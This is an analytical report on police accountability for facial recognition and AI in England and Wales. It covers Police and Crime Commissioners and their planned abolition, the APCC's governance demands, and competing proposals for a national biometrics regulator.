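Fraser Sampson, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner from 2021 to 2023, treated PCCs as one way to hold the police to account for most of his term, though he is sometimes counted among their critics. Sampson (2021), in *Accountability in action*, wrote that citizens should be able to hold police decision-makers to account directly or "through their democratically elected local policing bodies". He opposed outright bans on police use of a technology, arguing that whoever imposed the ban would have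 to be right in every situation.

In his next annual report, *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2023), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner said that elected policing bodies would have "a critical role to play in the future" because new technology needed community support. He drew attention to the 37% figure for police and crime plans and raised it with the APCC. He had met several PCCs and deputies after visiting their forces, and found the meetings helpful. But he did not think elected oversight was always enough, and asked whether the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance, should give judicial approval before some deployments of live facial recognition.

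In May 2023 the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner wrote to MPs about a bill that would have abolished his office. In the letter, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill* (2023), he said that his visits to police facilities helped elected policing bodies hold their forces to account. His example was the unlawful retention of large numbers of foreign law enforcement records. He knew of no "meaningful plan" for such work after his office closed. The bill fell before the 2024 general election, and the office survived.

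That help was already declining. Sampson visited 12 forces in the 15 months to March 2022 but only four in the following year, for lack of staff, according to his final report, Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2024). In it he credited PCCs, among others, with helping him confront the risks of Chinese surveillance cameras. He also wanted forces to have "a single, overarching approach from their elected local bodies" on drones, after a survey found that many forces knew little about the security risks. He was asking PCCs to do more, and perhaps hinting that they had been doing too little.

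He blamed others much more directly. He complained that the Home Office lacked interest and knowledge. In Computer Weekly's *Outgoing police tech watchdog warns of declining oversight*, he said he had been "shocked at how little the police and local authorities know" about their surveillance equipment.

Sampson's tone changed after the government announced that it would abolish PCCs. In February 2026, he wrote in *Official Recognition* that PCCs were supposed to close a democratic gap between the police and the public, "but we weren't ready for a sheriff". The remark is about whether Britain was ready for a single elected figure in charge of police oversight. He was no more enthusiastic about the Policing and Crime Boards that would replace PCCs in some areas, joking that painters should stock up on "Municipal Grey". He does not accuse PCCs of lacking technical expertise or of being too close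 to their chief constables in any of these comments.

By then Sampson was a non-executive director of Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops, according to the note at the end of his article. In the article he welcomes wider police use of the technology and praises its results for retailers. His directorship is a good reason to read that praise with care, but it has less bearing on his opinion of PCCs.

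### What campaigners want instead

Civil liberties campaigners have mostly directed their criticism at targets other than PCCs. In June 2022 the office of Sampson, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, held a public debate on police facial recognition at the London School of Economics, which about 150 people attended in person or online. His list of speakers included people from South Wales Police, the ICO and Big Brother Watch, but no PCC. At the debate, Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch warned that people could become involuntary participants in a permanent police identity parade. Concerns raised in the debate included bias, accuracy, the legal basis for deployments and the need for independent authorisation.

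Civil society groups, lawyers and politicians raised similar objections with Computer Weekly to the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition. They criticised the force for building watchlists from custody images it held unlawfully. They also questioned whether the results justified the intrusion, since six deployments in the first half of 2022 had scanned 144,366 people and led to eight arrests. They argued that even perfectly accurate software would be used against ethnic minorities and political protesters.

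These objections concern the technology and the current law, and civil society groups have repeatedly sought new national regulation to address them. Carlo's court case likewise challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy, not the mayor's supervision of it. Making PCCs more independent would do little to satisfy such critics, because PCCs cannot ban live facial recognition or authorise its deployment.

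## What have commissioners proposed, and what will replace them?

The APCC has asked for some of the national regulation that campaigners want, but with PCCs keeping a central role. In 2021 it joined police chiefs in asking for a clearer legal basis for new police technology, although Alun Michael preferred values to detailed rules. Its demands have since become more specific, and it has continued to make them since November 2025, when the government announced plans to abolish PCCs.

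### What the APCC has asked for

In their December 2025 statement on bias in the PND search, Preston and colleagues wrote that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework". They asked for independent assessment of a technology before the police deploy it, continuing oversight afterwards, "full transparency", and accountability to the public when things go wrong. They also called on the government and the police to work with "those responsible for policing governance, locally and nationally".

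The commissioners did not say who should carry out the assessment or whether a bad result should stop a force from using the tool. An assessment alone would not have been enough in the case they complained about, because police chiefs went back to the lower threshold even after learning of the bias.

By 2026 the APCC's joint leads on AI governance were John Tizard, the PCC for Bedfordshire, and Chris Nelson, the PCC for Gloucestershire. In a presentation to a digital policing conference that March, the APCC (2026) said PCCs already oversaw AI through ethics committees, regular meetings with chief constables, and policy directions such as memoranda of understanding. A memorandum could be the most useful of these if it committed the force to tell the PCC about a new tool before buying it. The APCC also gives PCCs guidance and resources on AI. In *Ensuring effective and ethical governance of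 new technology in policing*, Tizard offered the steps he had taken with his own force as a contribution to a national framework "with PCCs at the centre".

The APCC's most ambitious demand was for "tripartite governance" of Police.AI, with control shared by the Home Office, chief constables and PCCs. Police.AI is a national centre with £115 million over three years to spread the use of AI across all 43 forces. Under this proposal, PCCs would help chief constables buy technology ethically and would scrutinise the centre itself. This would have filled a gap, since a PCC's right to information covers only the local force.

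When Police.AI launched in June 2026, Tizard and Nelson were more accommodating. They said in the APCC statement that AI was already making a major contribution in many forces and that "more must follow". They looked forward to working with the Home Office on "robust and transparent governance", but did not repeat the demand for a share of control.

Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, was much less satisfied, telling Storer in *Who governs police AI?* that without a single legal framework the centre's promised safeguards amounted to self-regulation. Storer also describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. In December, Preston and colleagues had known of no such harm to an individual from the PND search.

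The APCC supports its case with a survey by CENTRIC, a research centre on terrorism and organised crime where Fraser Sampson is a professor. Sampson reports in *UK citizens say the police should be using AI* that the researchers questioned 10,114 people across the UK, aged from 14 to over 85. Three quarters wanted mandatory accountability arrangements before the police used AI, and fewer than 20% thought there was enough accountability already. Support was highest for using AI to identify terrorists and people who sexually exploit children, and lowest for automating services such as 999 calls.

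Sampson reports that 61.3% supported police use of AI if it came with strong accountability, oversight and safeguards. In its presentation, the APCC described them as people who "strongly support it", omitting the condition even though that is the part of the finding that helps its argument.

Sampson does not explain how CENTRIC recruited its respondents. The centre has also developed an accountability framework and software for police bodies, so it has some interest in finding a demand for them. Even if the figures are right, they do not show that people want an elected politician to provide accountability, and a national regulator might satisfy the public just as well.

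### Mayors and boards

The government announced on 13 November 2025 that it would abolish PCCs when their terms end in May 2028. It would also end separate policing elections and scrap the police and crime panels, according to the ministerial statement carried by Westminster Brief. The government expected to save at least £100 million during the present Parliament, and the Home Office expected to save about £20 million a year after that. The government's main complaint was that PCCs had failed to connect with the public. According to the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), 41% of people do not know that their PCC exists.

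Mayors will take over from commissioners where they can. The police reform white paper of January 2026 proposes Policing and Crime Boards for other areas. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the Lords that councils would nominate the members and a chair would come from among them (Parallel Parliament, *National Police Service Debate*, 2026). Mansfield (2026) reports in *Could UK policing reforms provide a roadmap to devolved policing in Wales?* that Wales will need its own system, even though policing is not devolved there.

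The APCC's chair criticised the decision a few days later in a speech to police leaders (APCC, 2025). The chair warned of an "accountability vacuum" just as the government was strengthening the national centre of policing. The speech also described the boards as "more reminiscent of the old Police Authorities", said they would lack direct accountability, and pointed out that the mayoral model, which the government likes, replicates the PCC model.

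Kyle Genner, a cabinet member at Durham County Council, said that something like the old police authorities "might represent the most effective solution", according to the Teesdale Mercury's *Claims county will lose out if police reforms go ahead* (2026). The newspaper describes the replacement boards as made up of council leaders, so councils like his stand to gain from the change. Joy Allen, the Durham PCC, who stands to lose her job, called abolition an "ill-thought-through proposal".

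For facial recognition, a change in who buys the technology may matter more than the choice between a PCC and a board. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the white paper proposes that a new National Police Service should buy technology centrally to allow "more rapid deployment". PCCs have had most influence before a purchase. If the National Police Service buys the technology, mayors and boards may inherit the PCCs' powers over budgets and contracts but have far fewer chances to use them on technology.

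Merging police forces could weaken local influence further. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former Metropolitan Police Commissioner, has reviewed the number of forces for the Home Secretary, and Shaw (2026) reports in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* that he is believed to have recommended fewer than a dozen. Shaw writes that Swindon and Land's End could then share a force. Either the boards or mayors within that region would have to share oversight of the chief constable, or one very large board would have to represent the whole region.

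### A regulator with powers of enforcement

The Home Office opened a consultation on facial recognition law on 4 December 2025, the day it published the National Physical Laboratory's results. The consultation's *Options assessment* counted PCCs among a "patchwork" of overseers, along with the Information Commissioner, the inspectorate and several others, and called the arrangement "fragmented and difficult to understand".

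The Home Office promised in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but it took almost nine months from the closing date in February. It received 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails from people and organisations, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

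The Local Government Association is the membership body for councils, whose leaders may soon sit on the boards. In its reply, *Legal framework for using facial recognition in law enforcement*, the association supported requiring permission from an independent national body for high-risk uses, such as deployments at protests or schools and experiments with new technology. It also wanted the law to consider how local bodies could "scrutinise or challenge" deployments, but it did not offer to have councils assess the software themselves.

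The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), a new independent body will take over the work of the present overseers and add to it. It will be able to check whether the police follow the rules and act against a force that does not. Other public bodies will come under the framework too.

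According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A statutory code of practice will set rules for every force. A specific law will limit facial recognition to occasions when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which is a loose standard unless the code tightens it. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

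No PCC has had that power. But the announcement describes enforcement against a force that has broken the rules, and does not require the force to get the regulator's permission first. It also does not mention PCCs, mayors or the new boards, so it leaves open whether the regulator would have to share its findings with the people who hold the chief constable to account.

William Webster, the present Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had worried in the spring that "meaningful oversight of technology" would get "watered down" while the argument over PCCs and mergers took up everyone's attention, Storer reports. In November he welcomed the government's plans, especially the compliance powers, and said that a single body should help to clear up a cluttered system. He still had seven questions, which he set out in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's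 statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026):

- What governance, accountability and oversight will the Act itself guarantee, and what will it leave to the code of practice?
- How will the law measure necessity and proportionality?
- Who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable?
- What will "meaningful oversight" involve in practice?
- How will national technical and operational standards emerge?
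- How will anyone enforce compliance by businesses?
- Will the new body have adequate resources?

The question of who decides whether a force should have the tool matters most when comparing the regulator with PCCs. Without an answer, the government has a body that can punish misuse but no settled way of making that decision. The question about resources comes from Webster's experience of running a small office.

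All of this depends on the Police Reform Bill, which is also supposed to abolish PCCs and create the National Police Service. The government announced the bill in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister that summer, and on 17 November Webster was still waiting for the bill to reach Parliament. Parliamentary sessions usually last about a year. A bill that has not passed by the end of a session normally falls unless MPs or peers agree to carry it over (Ghazi, 2026, *What is Before Parliament?*).

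The mergers are the most contentious part. Shaw reports that 29 PCCs and two deputy mayors, 11 of the 31 from Labour, have written to Burnham asking him to stop the mergers, and that Burnham is believed to be lukewarm about them. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, has since emphasised the local part of her plans. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) promises about 200 local commands, each with a named commander accountable to the community and to elected officials. If the dispute delays the whole bill, it will delay the facial recognition regulator too. Without a new Act, the next PCC elections would be due in May 2028.

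MPs may influence the design before then. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November and is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027. One of its questions is what governance would keep the use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence.

### Who would approve, inspect and answer for a tool?

Academics working on PROBabLE Futures, a four-year, £4.2 million research project on AI in criminal justice, have proposed a much stricter regulator than the government's. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues argue that the law should regulate what the police do with people's data, regardless of the technology, because a list of technologies would soon be out of date. Under their plan, carrying out a listed activity would be an offence unless the police had met the legal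 conditions. Parliament used the same structure for surveillance in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*.

Riskier uses would face stricter conditions. For a low-risk use, such as a camera that switches on when it detects a body, the police would follow a code and record the use in a transparency register. Retrospective facial recognition would count as medium risk, so a force would also have to notify the regulator and register the results of scientific tests. Live facial recognition would count as high risk, so the regulator would have to accept the underlying science, certify the product and authorise the particular use before a force could begin, with special arrangements for emergencies.

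Oswald and colleagues also want the regulator to inspect forces, issue enforcement orders and prosecute if necessary. They would not accept arrest counts alone as proof that a tool works. In interviews with police officers, they found a "worrying susceptibility" to suppliers who repackage basic tools as bespoke AI. They also found that forces were separately trying to solve identical problems.

| | APCC | Oswald and colleagues | Government |
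|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a tool? | The chief constable, after an independent assessment | The regulator for high-risk uses; the force for others, under a code | Not settled, but the tool must pass independent tests for bias |
| Who inspects its use? | PCCs and ethics committees, with continuing independent oversight | The regulator | The new oversight body |
| Who answers to local people? | The PCC or mayor | The regulator consults the public, but nobody elected has a defined part | The mayor or Policing and Crime Board, with no stated link to the regulator |

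Either regulator would largely address the criticism that PCCs lack expertise, because a board member would only have to ask whether the regulator had tested the tool and what it had found, rather than interpret false positive rates. The APCC's plan would also help if the independent assessors were competent, but commissioners would still need to know what to do about a poor result.

Oswald and colleagues propose a public register that would let a PCC, a board or a journalist see what a force was using. This is the best answer to the complaint that nobody tells local overseers the facts. They also want a code to govern changes to match thresholds, which would have covered the police chiefs' decision to reverse the safer PND setting. But they class retrospective searches as medium risk, so a force could start using a tool like the PND search without the regulator's approval, as long as it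 had registered the test results. The APCC demands a share in running Police.AI, which would give local overseers information earlier, while the national centre was still choosing what to promote.

The APCC's plan would do the least to make oversight more independent, because PCCs would still judge technology that they had funded and promoted. A regulator would make that conflict of interest less dangerous, because someone else would also check the technology. But mayors will inherit the full conflict, and the government has not said who will scrutinise them once the police and crime panels are gone.

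A board might do better in one respect, because its members would come from several councils and be less likely to have staked their reputations on the same technology. But they may have a different conflict of interest. Many councils run CCTV, and Webster expects facial recognition to become part of existing camera networks, so council leaders could end up scrutinising police software that runs on their own councils' cameras.

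Mayors and boards will take over from PCCs the question of whether residents want facial recognition at all, and national approval could make it harder for them to press. A chief constable could answer local objections by saying that the tool had passed its tests and the regulator was satisfied. A board that still objected would have to argue that a lawful, accurate system was wrong for its area, probably without having had any say in buying it.
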